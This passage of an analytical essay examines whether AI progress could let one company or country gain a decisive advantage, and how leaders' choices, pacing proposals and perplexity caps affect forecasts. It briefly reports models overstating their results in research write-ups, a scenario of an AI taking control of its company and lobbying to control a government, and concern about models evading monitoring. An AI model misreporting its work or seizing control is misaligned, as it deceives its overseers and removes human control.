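Kokotajlo still thought a narrower claim was probably true, that a single company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would gain a decisive advantage. The model gives this some support if progress is fast enough. At ten times the old pace, none of the leads in the table reaches three years. At 100 times the old pace, Kokotajlo's threshold would be under four months. After five years at that pace, a leader that finds 30% of its new ideas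 itself, against a rival that finds two thirds as many, would be almost seven months ahead, while a leader that finds only 10% would be less than six weeks ahead.

The 30% figure therefore matters less than how much the next rival discovers. Outsiders can't easily measure an actor's share of research, and its share of compute is only a rough substitute. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but much of the rest wasn't used for frontier research.

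Christiano found a decisive advantage plausible for a major state but not for a company. He expected that a world power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and sooner if progress sped up. A state can also do things that no company can, such as ordering several laboratories to share their secrets only with each other. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company using its AI to lobby and manoeuvre until it controlled the United States government, not going to war with it. The AI might have taken control of the company first.

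### An economy that outgrows the others

A country might also come to dominate just by growing, without attacking anybody. Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the article speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

Rich economies today grow by a few per cent a year whatever their size, so their relative positions change slowly. They can't turn extra output into extra workers. If AI and robots could do all human work, a country could spend its output on more of them, they would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. Most economists don't expect this, as Davidson acknowledges. He represents it with the equation

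Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. An economy that follows this equation has a percentage growth rate of k times its current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. The table compares two of them, with starting outputs of 2 and 1 and k = 0.01. At first they grow by 2% and 1% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
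|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it can describe a real economy only until it hits some limit. The smaller economy follows the same path 50 years behind, so in year 50 it reaches an output of 2, where the larger one began. As with projects that hoard all their ideas, the lead in time stays the same, but faster growth turns it into a larger and larger lead in output.

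If two economies follow the same growth path and double every d months, a lead of m months makes the leader 2^(m/d) times as large as the follower. A lead that is trivial when growth is slow can therefore be overwhelming when growth is fast.

| Time for output to double | Size advantage from a 6-month lead | Size advantage from an 11-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 24 years (about 3% a year) | 1.01-fold | 1.03-fold |
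| 2 years | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 year | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 3 months | 4-fold | 13-fold |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 2,048-fold |

Davidson's example starts with a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which is a 14-year lead at 3% growth. If both economies eventually double every two years and the lead is still 14 years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. He thinks factories and robots could one day double in weeks.

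### Trade, supply chains and copying

Davidson's first difficulty is that countries that trade with each other grow together, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the rest could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

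Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach 50% of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its ratio to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would have about 73% of the total. The same increase would give China two thirds. But Britain's rise took 400 years and ended at 8%, so it is poor evidence that any country could reach 50%.

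A bloc of countries starts closer to a majority of world output than a single country does. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of it, but their share would fall below half without Australia.

Shared supply chains are another obstacle for a leader. No country can make advanced chips by itself, and if the United States lost access to ASML, it would have to rediscover how to build the company's machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have most of the world's output, and if its output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also threaten to end trade in order to negotiate better terms, or withdraw gradually. Davidson therefore doubts that supply chains would stop a determined leader.

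He worries much more about copying. Japan and South Korea grew faster than the United States for decades after the Second World War, partly by adopting technology developed elsewhere. He argues that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to imitate just by announcing it with a graph of performance against computing time. Laboratories can train on the output of any model they can buy access to, and engineers can take apart any robot or chip they can obtain.

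Trade would also spread the technology. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn enormous sums by selling their services abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI instructs German workers on how to convert existing factories to make advanced robots, which then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies, which would make the country poorer in the short run.

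Davidson concludes that one country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks this might happen if a small group seized power and pursued dominance, or if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind.

In the online discussion of the article, Kokotajlo thought Davidson overrated copying because people would still copy at human speed. If the leader's economy ran 100 times as fast as normal, foreign engineers would need months to understand a product and build their own, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also stop, because no human employee would know the important secrets. Davidson answered that rivals would also have AI, and that copying is easier than inventing because it starts with clues. He agreed that spying would decline, but thought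 publishing and selling products spread more knowledge than spies did.

Kokotajlo had been picturing rivals with only human engineers or much weaker AI, while Davidson had been picturing rivals with AI almost as good as the leader's. Davidson then estimated that, during a very fast improvement in AI software, a six-month lead could equal having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. He accepted that German firms using six-month-old Chinese AI might well fail to keep up.

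But he also expected software progress to level off eventually, after which rivals would get AI about as good as the leader's. If transforming the world's factories still took years, rivals would have time to catch up. The disagreement was then about how fast physical production could grow. Davidson was unsure whether factories and robots could double in less than three months so soon after the software boom. Kokotajlo expected them to grow fast enough for the leader to pass half of world output before its rivals caught up.

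A successful bloc could also split. If 51 people out of 100 can combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25, and everyone who foresees this has a reason not to form the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this would deter a single country, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. He adds that a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

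A single company would have to do much more. It would need to gain a monopoly on the best AI and then acquire more than half of the world's productive capital before losing that monopoly. Davidson puts the world's stock of buildings, machines and other physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of it and nine months left would need its capital to double every month, which would give it $512 trillion. If its capital took a year to double, which is what Davidson expects soon after AI can do all human work, the company would end with $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the nine months should start after the software boom, when the AI would be far better. This made the scenario more plausible to him, though he would still bet against it.

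Economic size may also matter less than the argument assumes. A fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace replied to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States can't dominate either because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. Another reader responded that a country with 70% to 99% of world output might eventually develop defences against nuclear attack. If so, an economic lead would become decisive only once it had produced those defences, and neither GDP nor a general AI index would show when that happened.

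### The White House and a second Great Divergence

The "Great Divergence" is historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) whether AI would cause another. It ranks the United States first on most measures, with China second and the European Union third. In April the White House repeated the comparison with the Industrial Revolution in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report.

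The council's data show that much higher private investment in AI did not give the United States a long lead. In 2024, private investment was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, the next largest. The Chinese state also spends heavily. The United States had produced 154 of the world's 331 large AI systems. But the council quotes a Microsoft study that found only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the American frontier. Diffusion is a likely reason the gap was so small.

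The council largely leaves out the case that concerns Davidson, AI that can do everything humans can, though it notes Robin Hanson's estimate that such AI would raise growth to 45% a year. At that rate output doubles in less than two years, roughly the speed at which Davidson's argument begins to matter. An 11-month lead would still make the leading economy only about 1.4 times as large as an otherwise identical follower. If output doubled every three months, the same lead would make it 13 times as large. The small gaps in the council's data are therefore reassuring only as long as growth stays near its present pace.

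American policy also pulls in both directions. The administration describes technology exports as a route to global dominance, but selling AI widely is close to the opposite of hoarding it, and Davidson expects exports to be one of the main ways rivals catch up. The United States has also formed Pax Silica, a partnership with friendly countries across the AI supply chain, from Japan to Qatar. It could become the beginning of the kind of bloc Davidson describes, but its present purpose is much more modest.

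### Does better AI help a laboratory stay ahead?

A leading laboratory might extend its lead by using its best model to develop the next one. If this made its research 20% faster than its rivals' and nothing leaked, its lead would grow by 2.4 months each year. If its research were twice as fast as theirs, the lead would grow by a year each year. If every laboratory had equally good assistance, none would gain on the others, and rivals would need less time to cover any given gap in ideas.

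Google looked for such an acceleration in its own work in October 2026, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. By then AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes in which AI did about three quarters of the work rose from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

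AI's share of the code can double without research becoming much faster, because writing code is only one part of research. If it takes up a fraction c of the total time and AI makes it s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1/(1 − c + c/s)

If coding takes up 40% of a project's time (c = 0.4), a tenfold speed-up in coding makes the whole project 1.56 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 1.67 times as fast. These numbers are illustrative, and the real gain would be smaller if people had to spend longer checking the results. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* is a first attempt to list the work involved in an AI company's research, and it includes more than sixty tasks in six categories.

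Google's internal measure of capability had also risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the model has not reached Google's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research, according to Google's description of it. FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at roughly 30%.

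In an interview published on 29 November, seven weeks after Argon's release, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (using AI to help build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He seemed to disagree with his company's report. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

Both statements may be true. AI could be doing a lot of useful work while overall progress stays on trend, perhaps because new improvements are getting harder to find. The laboratory may also have sped up since it collected the evidence for its report. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster research. Incentives could have affected both accounts. A chief executive benefits from appearing to have momentum, while a finding of acceleration in the safety report would have brought Google closer to thresholds that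 call for stricter safeguards. The report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it rests on a stricter test than a remark in an interview does.

In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested something closer to original research by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results can't be fairly compared with those of the older models. Their knowledge of it is also a small example of diffusion, since a published method had become known to other companies' models.

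A test of open-ended research had a similar result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents tackled the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors graded the results and rejected both. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and other graders might have been more lenient.

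AI has had more success at improving existing designs. *An apple-picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In October 2024 a human contestant introduced a new training algorithm, Muon, which cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Contestants have credited AI systems with helping on four recent improvements. In separate work, an AI method made part of the AlphaFold protein system run more than 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who set that task said the AI's strategy resembled the best human ones "but executed better".

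Anthropic may be further along than Google. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026. It compares AI's progress to the career of an employee who first carries out precise instructions, then finds ways to reach a given goal, and finally decides which problems are worth working on. Anthropic still saw a gap between its models and a system that could design its own successor.

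The evidence doesn't show that AI doubled Anthropic's pace while Google's stayed the same, which would be the compounding lead that worries Kokotajlo. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled doesn't identify the cause, and Anthropic credited human research for Mythos Preview. The failures in the October test and the two case studies involved models that companies have since surpassed, so they are stronger evidence of the limits on what AI could contribute in mid-2026 than of the limits now.

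### A correct curve and a wrong forecast

Even a lead that did compound might not show up in a world total. Suppose world output is 100 and a forecaster expects it to grow by 3% a year for 20 years, reaching 181, with the largest country keeping its 25% share. The table shows what happens if that country instead grows by 7.6% a year while output everywhere else falls slightly.

| | Now | Year 20, as expected | Year 20, one country pulls ahead |
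|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 100 | 181 | 181 |
| Largest country | 25 | 45 | 108 |
| Everyone else | 75 | 135 | 72 |
| Largest country's share | 25% | 25% | 60% |

The forecast of total output is exactly right in both cases. But someone who used it to predict living standards, military power or bargaining strength in the rest of the world would be badly wrong, because other countries would have about half the output the forecaster expected. The largest country passes 50% of world output in year 16, but a chart of the total shows no break in the trend that year.

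Plotting each country's share would reveal this kind of change, but perhaps not early enough. In the example using Davidson's equation, the larger economy's share rises from 67% to 75% in the first 25 years. A straight line through those points gives 83% in year 49, but the equation gives 98% because the share rises fastest near the end.

National shares can also hide who owns the output. If American companies own the robots in Davidson's German factories, what the robots make still counts towards German GDP. Germany could tax that output, which would give its government some real power. But world production could appear as widely spread as ever in the statistics while one foreign company owned most of the profits and all of the knowledge needed to build the next generation of robots.

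Control can change hands even faster than ownership. Kokotajlo imagines the US government merging the country's competing AI companies into one project in the name of beating China, with the most advanced company's leaders in charge. This would reduce the number of independent decision-makers among those companies to one without requiring new chips or a better model, so the aggregate and frontier trends would continue as before on the day of the merger.

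## What happens to a forecast when the leader can choose the trend?

The managers of a merged American AI project could keep training models at the old pace, speed up or stop. Past data would do little to help a forecaster guess which, because the data come from years when the companies were competing. Economists had the same problem in the 1970s, when they used old statistics to predict the effects of new government policies.

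### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship fitted under one policy can change when the policy does, because people's decisions depend partly on the policy they expect. Inflation and unemployment provide the standard example of this argument, now called the Lucas critique. Suppose that

u = 5 − 0.5 × (π − πᵉ)

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected, all in per cent. While the central bank aims for 2% and everyone expects 2%, a year of 4% inflation brings unemployment down to 4%. An economist who plots such years finds that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A government might then hold inflation at 6%, hoping for 3% unemployment. But people would come to expect 6%, and unemployment would return to 5%.

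Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and what they can do, which a new policy does not change. Many economists think his critique matters less when a policy change is small or temporary, because people may hardly react to it.

A laboratory's spending can produce the same kind of error. Suppose a leading laboratory increases its training compute fourfold a year when a rival is less than six months behind, and twofold otherwise. If the race was close in every past year, the data show steady fourfold growth. Extrapolating that trend for two years predicts 16-fold growth, but if the lead stays above six months, compute grows only fourfold. The forecast fails even though the laboratory follows the same rule throughout, because the past data include only close races.

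### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can also change people's behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on this effect, begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that altered the outcome. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for their reactions. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast will match the outcome it causes.

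Juan Perdomo and three colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020, under the name performative prediction. They let D(θ) stand for the data that appear after someone starts using a model with parameters θ. The model is stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ*)

where ℓ is the model's error on one data point. They proved that refitting the model again and again leads to a stable one if the data respond weakly enough to each change and the error function is well behaved.

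The next table applies this to a forecast f of how many ECI points the frontier will gain in a year. The forecaster first predicts 10, then each year predicts the previous year's gain. The formulas are invented.

| Response to the forecast | Gain that follows | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| High forecasts attract investment | 8 + 0.4f | 10, 12, 12.8, 13.1 |
| High forecasts make laboratories cautious | 20 − 0.5f | 10, 15, 12.5, 13.8 |
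| High forecasts make them very cautious | 30 − 1.25f | 10, 17.5, 8.1, 19.8 |

A forecast of 13.3 would come true in all three cases. Refitting reaches 13.3 in the first two. In the third, a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by more than a point, so refitting makes the forecast swing further and further from 13.3.

If a single dominant laboratory reacts to forecasts, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the frontier gains 20 points unless the forecast is above 15, in which case the laboratory slows down and the frontier gains only 5. Any forecast up to 15 is then too low, and anything higher is too high. If there were a hundred laboratories with different thresholds, the total gain would fall more gradually as the forecast rose, making it easier to find a forecast that matches its outcome.

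The forecaster could still give calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always find such predictions, even when the predictions influence events. It adds that these predictions aren't always desirable. For example, a forecast of a bank run can be accurate because it caused the run.

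### Performative power

Some firms can move people much more than others. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this for firms that run algorithmic systems, such as recommendation platforms. For a firm in a market of n people, including those who use its rivals,

P = the maximum over actions f in F of (1/n) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here F is the set of actions open to the firm, z(u) describes person u now, and z_f(u) describes the same person if the firm takes action f. The function dist measures how different the two descriptions are, and E averages over chance. Performative power is therefore the largest average change the firm could cause. Hardt and colleagues show in a simple model that a monopoly maximises it and competition and outside options reduce it.

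Suppose an AI company can alter its system in ways that force customers to rewrite their software. Customers will accept up to 10 hours of rewriting before they give up AI, but only 2 hours before they switch to a rival. Let F contain only the changes that drive nobody away. A monopolist that serves the whole market then has a power of 10 hours per person. If a rival takes 20% of the customers, the larger firm can affect only the other 80%, so its power, averaged over the whole market, falls to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 hours. The rival's power is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 hours. Losing a fifth of its customers to a rival has therefore reduced the larger firm's power by 84%. If switching took no effort, neither firm would have any power.

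These theories fit AI trends only loosely. Performative power concerns a firm's influence over the people in its market, while a frontier trend tracks what the firm builds. A laboratory with no influence over its customers can still decide how large a model to train. The proofs about refitting also assume plentiful data and many rounds, but a forecaster of AI in 2030 gets only one round. The Lucas critique fits better because it concerns only whether the decision-maker's rule will stay the same.

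### The year OpenAI trained a smaller model

OpenAI changed course in this way in 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 used about a sixteenth of that, which is less than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5 a few months earlier.

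Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did this because it was focusing on post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions. Competition probably contributed. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI seems to have thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

xAI raised the record for the largest training run to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with Grok 4, a month before GPT-5 came out. If GPT-5 had followed the old pattern, it would have doubled that record. OpenAI's decision to depart from the pattern therefore set the frontier compute trend back by about six months, assuming fourfold annual growth. If xAI hadn't trained Grok 4, GPT-4.5 would have kept the record.

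Other trends showed no setback. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on ECI, and OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so the size of a final run was already a poor guide to the company's effort. Epoch AI also expected the next model, GPT-6, to use more compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI learned to scale up post-training productively.

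### Chip export controls

The US government can change another country's compute trend without owning a laboratory. In October 2022 it banned exporting chips to China if they exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of chip-to-chip links. It has changed the rules repeatedly since.

| Date | American decision | Effect on what Nvidia could sell in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chip speed and links | A800 and H800, with slower links |
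| October 2023 | Tighter limits on computing speed | H20, with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | H20 sales stopped |
| Summer 2025 | Licences in return for 15% of the revenue | H20 again, though China discouraged purchases |
| December 2025 | H200 allowed for approved buyers, for a 25% cut | H200, about as fast as the H100 |

An analyst who extrapolated Chinese compute from any two years of this period would have assumed that the rules would stay the same, when they were about to change. Counting chips would also have been misleading, because a million H20s do only as much arithmetic as 150,000 H100s, although the H20's fast memory makes it much better at running models than at training them.

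In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new restrictions. Such a rush raises purchases before a rule and lowers them afterwards, so the drop makes the rule's effect look larger than it is.

Chinese companies also got around the export controls by renting chips in data centres abroad, and smugglers brought other chips into the country. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Huawei's 910C chip has about 80% of the H100's arithmetic speed on paper. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, which would equal about 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other analysts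 put Huawei's output several times higher, partly because it had a stock of parts made by TSMC. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips in China, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it is hard for production to expand quickly.

The export controls probably account for some of the gap between China's 10% share of the world's AI compute and America's 72%, but American companies also had far more money to spend. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The world's total compute probably changed much less than China's share, because other customers were waiting to buy nearly everything Nvidia could make.

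Scarcity may also have changed how much Chinese laboratories get from each chip. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each one to manage traffic over the slower links. By Lucas's reasoning, a relationship between compute and capability fitted to laboratories with plenty of chips may not hold for those that have to save them.

### A waiting period for AI research

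In the autumn of 2026, leading laboratories began proposing to slow their own progress. In September, Anthropic chief executive Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so work on the risks can keep up. In November, he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

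The speed limit is a waiting period before a laboratory may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, the proposed law would set it at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model, so the rule removes only the extra help the new one would give. Suppose the next generation would take W days with the old model's help, and the new model makes research m times as fast. With a wait of w days, no longer than W, the next generation takes

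w + (W − w)/m days

The table uses W = 120.

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 100 days | 102 | 110 | 115 |
| 1.5-fold | 80 days | 85 | 100 | 110 |
| 3-fold | 40 days | 49 | 80 | 100 |
| 10-fold | 12 days | 25 | 66 | 93 |

Even the 90-day wait barely changes the capability curve if AI speeds up research only a little, but the same wait makes each generation take almost eight times as long if AI makes research ten times as fast. The rule would therefore remove the steepest scenarios from a forecast and barely change the ordinary ones. It wouldn't directly limit how many chips anyone bought.

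Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and AI at a dangerous level. Six such waits would total at most 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law.

Anthropic's six-week delay is too small to detect on a public chart. At 14 ECI points a year, it amounts to 1.6 points, well within the uncertainty of a single model's score.

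Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who is making the proposal. Anthropic is winning the race, and Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. A wait that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, because those behind would have to wait too. This objection is a reason to have somebody else write the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule would fail to slow progress.

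### A ceiling instead of a speed limit

On 30 November, the day Anthropic's plan made the news, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

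Under such limits, capability would rise in steps rather than along a slope. The height of each step would depend on the agreement, and its length on how quickly safety researchers met the conditions. Past capability scores contain almost no information about either. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it, so a forecaster can't yet calculate even the first step.

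OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, which is how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and proposed that laboratories agree not to pass certain levels until people can understand and monitor AI well enough.

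Those figures showed a break in the trend that outsiders hadn't been able to measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new rate, holding the loss constant for three months would give up as much progress as OpenAI used to make in 21 months.

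Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own loss curve and three objections. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for solving problems, so it misses everything the model gains there. Figures in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, show how much that can be:

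| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites an even larger gap of 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss.

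Kaplan also thinks laboratories could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as good. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that occurs, but it could still be very capable. Cheating of this kind is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people use it as a target. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the law as related to performative prediction but distinct from it.

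The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models will pursue the wrong aims. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss along with a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

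### How much would a cap slow progress?

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the only direct estimate. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same ratio held for the leading laboratories, a cap would cut their progress from 14 ECI points a year to about 7, with a range of 5 to 10.5.

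Ivanov doubts that the result transfers to a world with a cap, and the Lucas critique explains why it might not. The 52% comes from years when companies could improve both pretraining and the later stages. Under a cap they would move people and chips from pretraining to the later stages, as Kaplan expects, and those stages might then improve faster than before. Ivanov therefore describes halving the pace as the most a cap could achieve. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models might already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

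Research on better pretraining methods would also continue while nobody was allowed to use them fully. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If the agreement ended, or one company broke it, capability could quickly return to near the old trend. Suppose the frontier stands at 174 and a one-year cap reduces its growth from 14 points to 7.3, so it reaches 181.3 instead of 188. If the laboratories then need three months to apply everything they have learned, the frontier climbs 10 points in that time, almost three times the normal rate. A forecaster who fitted a new line during the cap would have overestimated growth when the cap began and underestimated it when the cap ended.

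Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, preferably with limits on pretraining research too. They argue that the cap would be worse than nothing only if a later burst of progress did more harm than the delay did good. They also expect serious cheating to be noticeable, and think the companies could add rules about post-training later. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers perplexity a better measure than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

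Under a cap, curves that forecasters tend to treat as one would also diverge. Loss would stop falling and capability would rise more slowly, while total compute could keep growing as laboratories used it for reinforcement learning and serving customers.

### When a leader makes the trend steadier

Concentration could also make forecasting easier. A leader with a fixed plan can correct setbacks by hiring more people or renting more chips, so that errors don't accumulate. Suppose a trend departs from its expected path by a random amount each year, with standard deviation σ. If nobody corrects these departures, the standard deviation of the total error after ten years is √10 × σ, or about 3.2σ. If a leader removes half of the gap every year, the standard deviation never rises above

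σ/√(1 − 0.5²) = 1.15σ

The forecaster's typical error is then almost two thirds smaller, but the leader may change the plan. If the chance of a change is 5% each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40%. The error after a change could be enormous, because the leader chooses how far to depart from the plan.

A good forecasting record gives little warning of this. In the example, the plan has a 77% chance of surviving any given five years, and forecasts tested on a period when it survived would look excellent.

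AI is a weak example of a steady trend under one main leader. OpenAI held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for more than 90% of the 21 months up to June 2026, and Epoch AI describes the frontier's rise since September 2024 as linear. But Google and Anthropic were close behind for most of that time, so competition could equally explain the steady pace.

Stable aims also help insiders more than outsiders. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a firm with little performative power does best by adapting to people as they are, while one with more power gains by steering them. A powerful firm can make its own forecasts come true, but outsiders depend on what it tells them. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. A leader with more to protect might have kept the figures private, leaving a trend that only the leader could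 predict.

### What a leader can't choose

The supply of chips limits how fast even a determined leader can increase training compute. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers and put every chip into one 90-day run, it could have used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about ten times the compute used to train Grok 4, an increase that would take less than two years at the usual growth rate. No comparable limit applies to cutting compute, because a company can train a smaller model, or none, as soon as its managers decide to. A leader can therefore cause a sudden slowdown more easily than a sudden jump.

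Suppliers further limit the leader's choice. A laboratory that wants more compute needs TSMC to make chips, cloud companies to house them and power companies to supply electricity, and each of these has other customers. Long contracts also make it costly to slow down. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, which it will owe whether or not it trains models at full speed.

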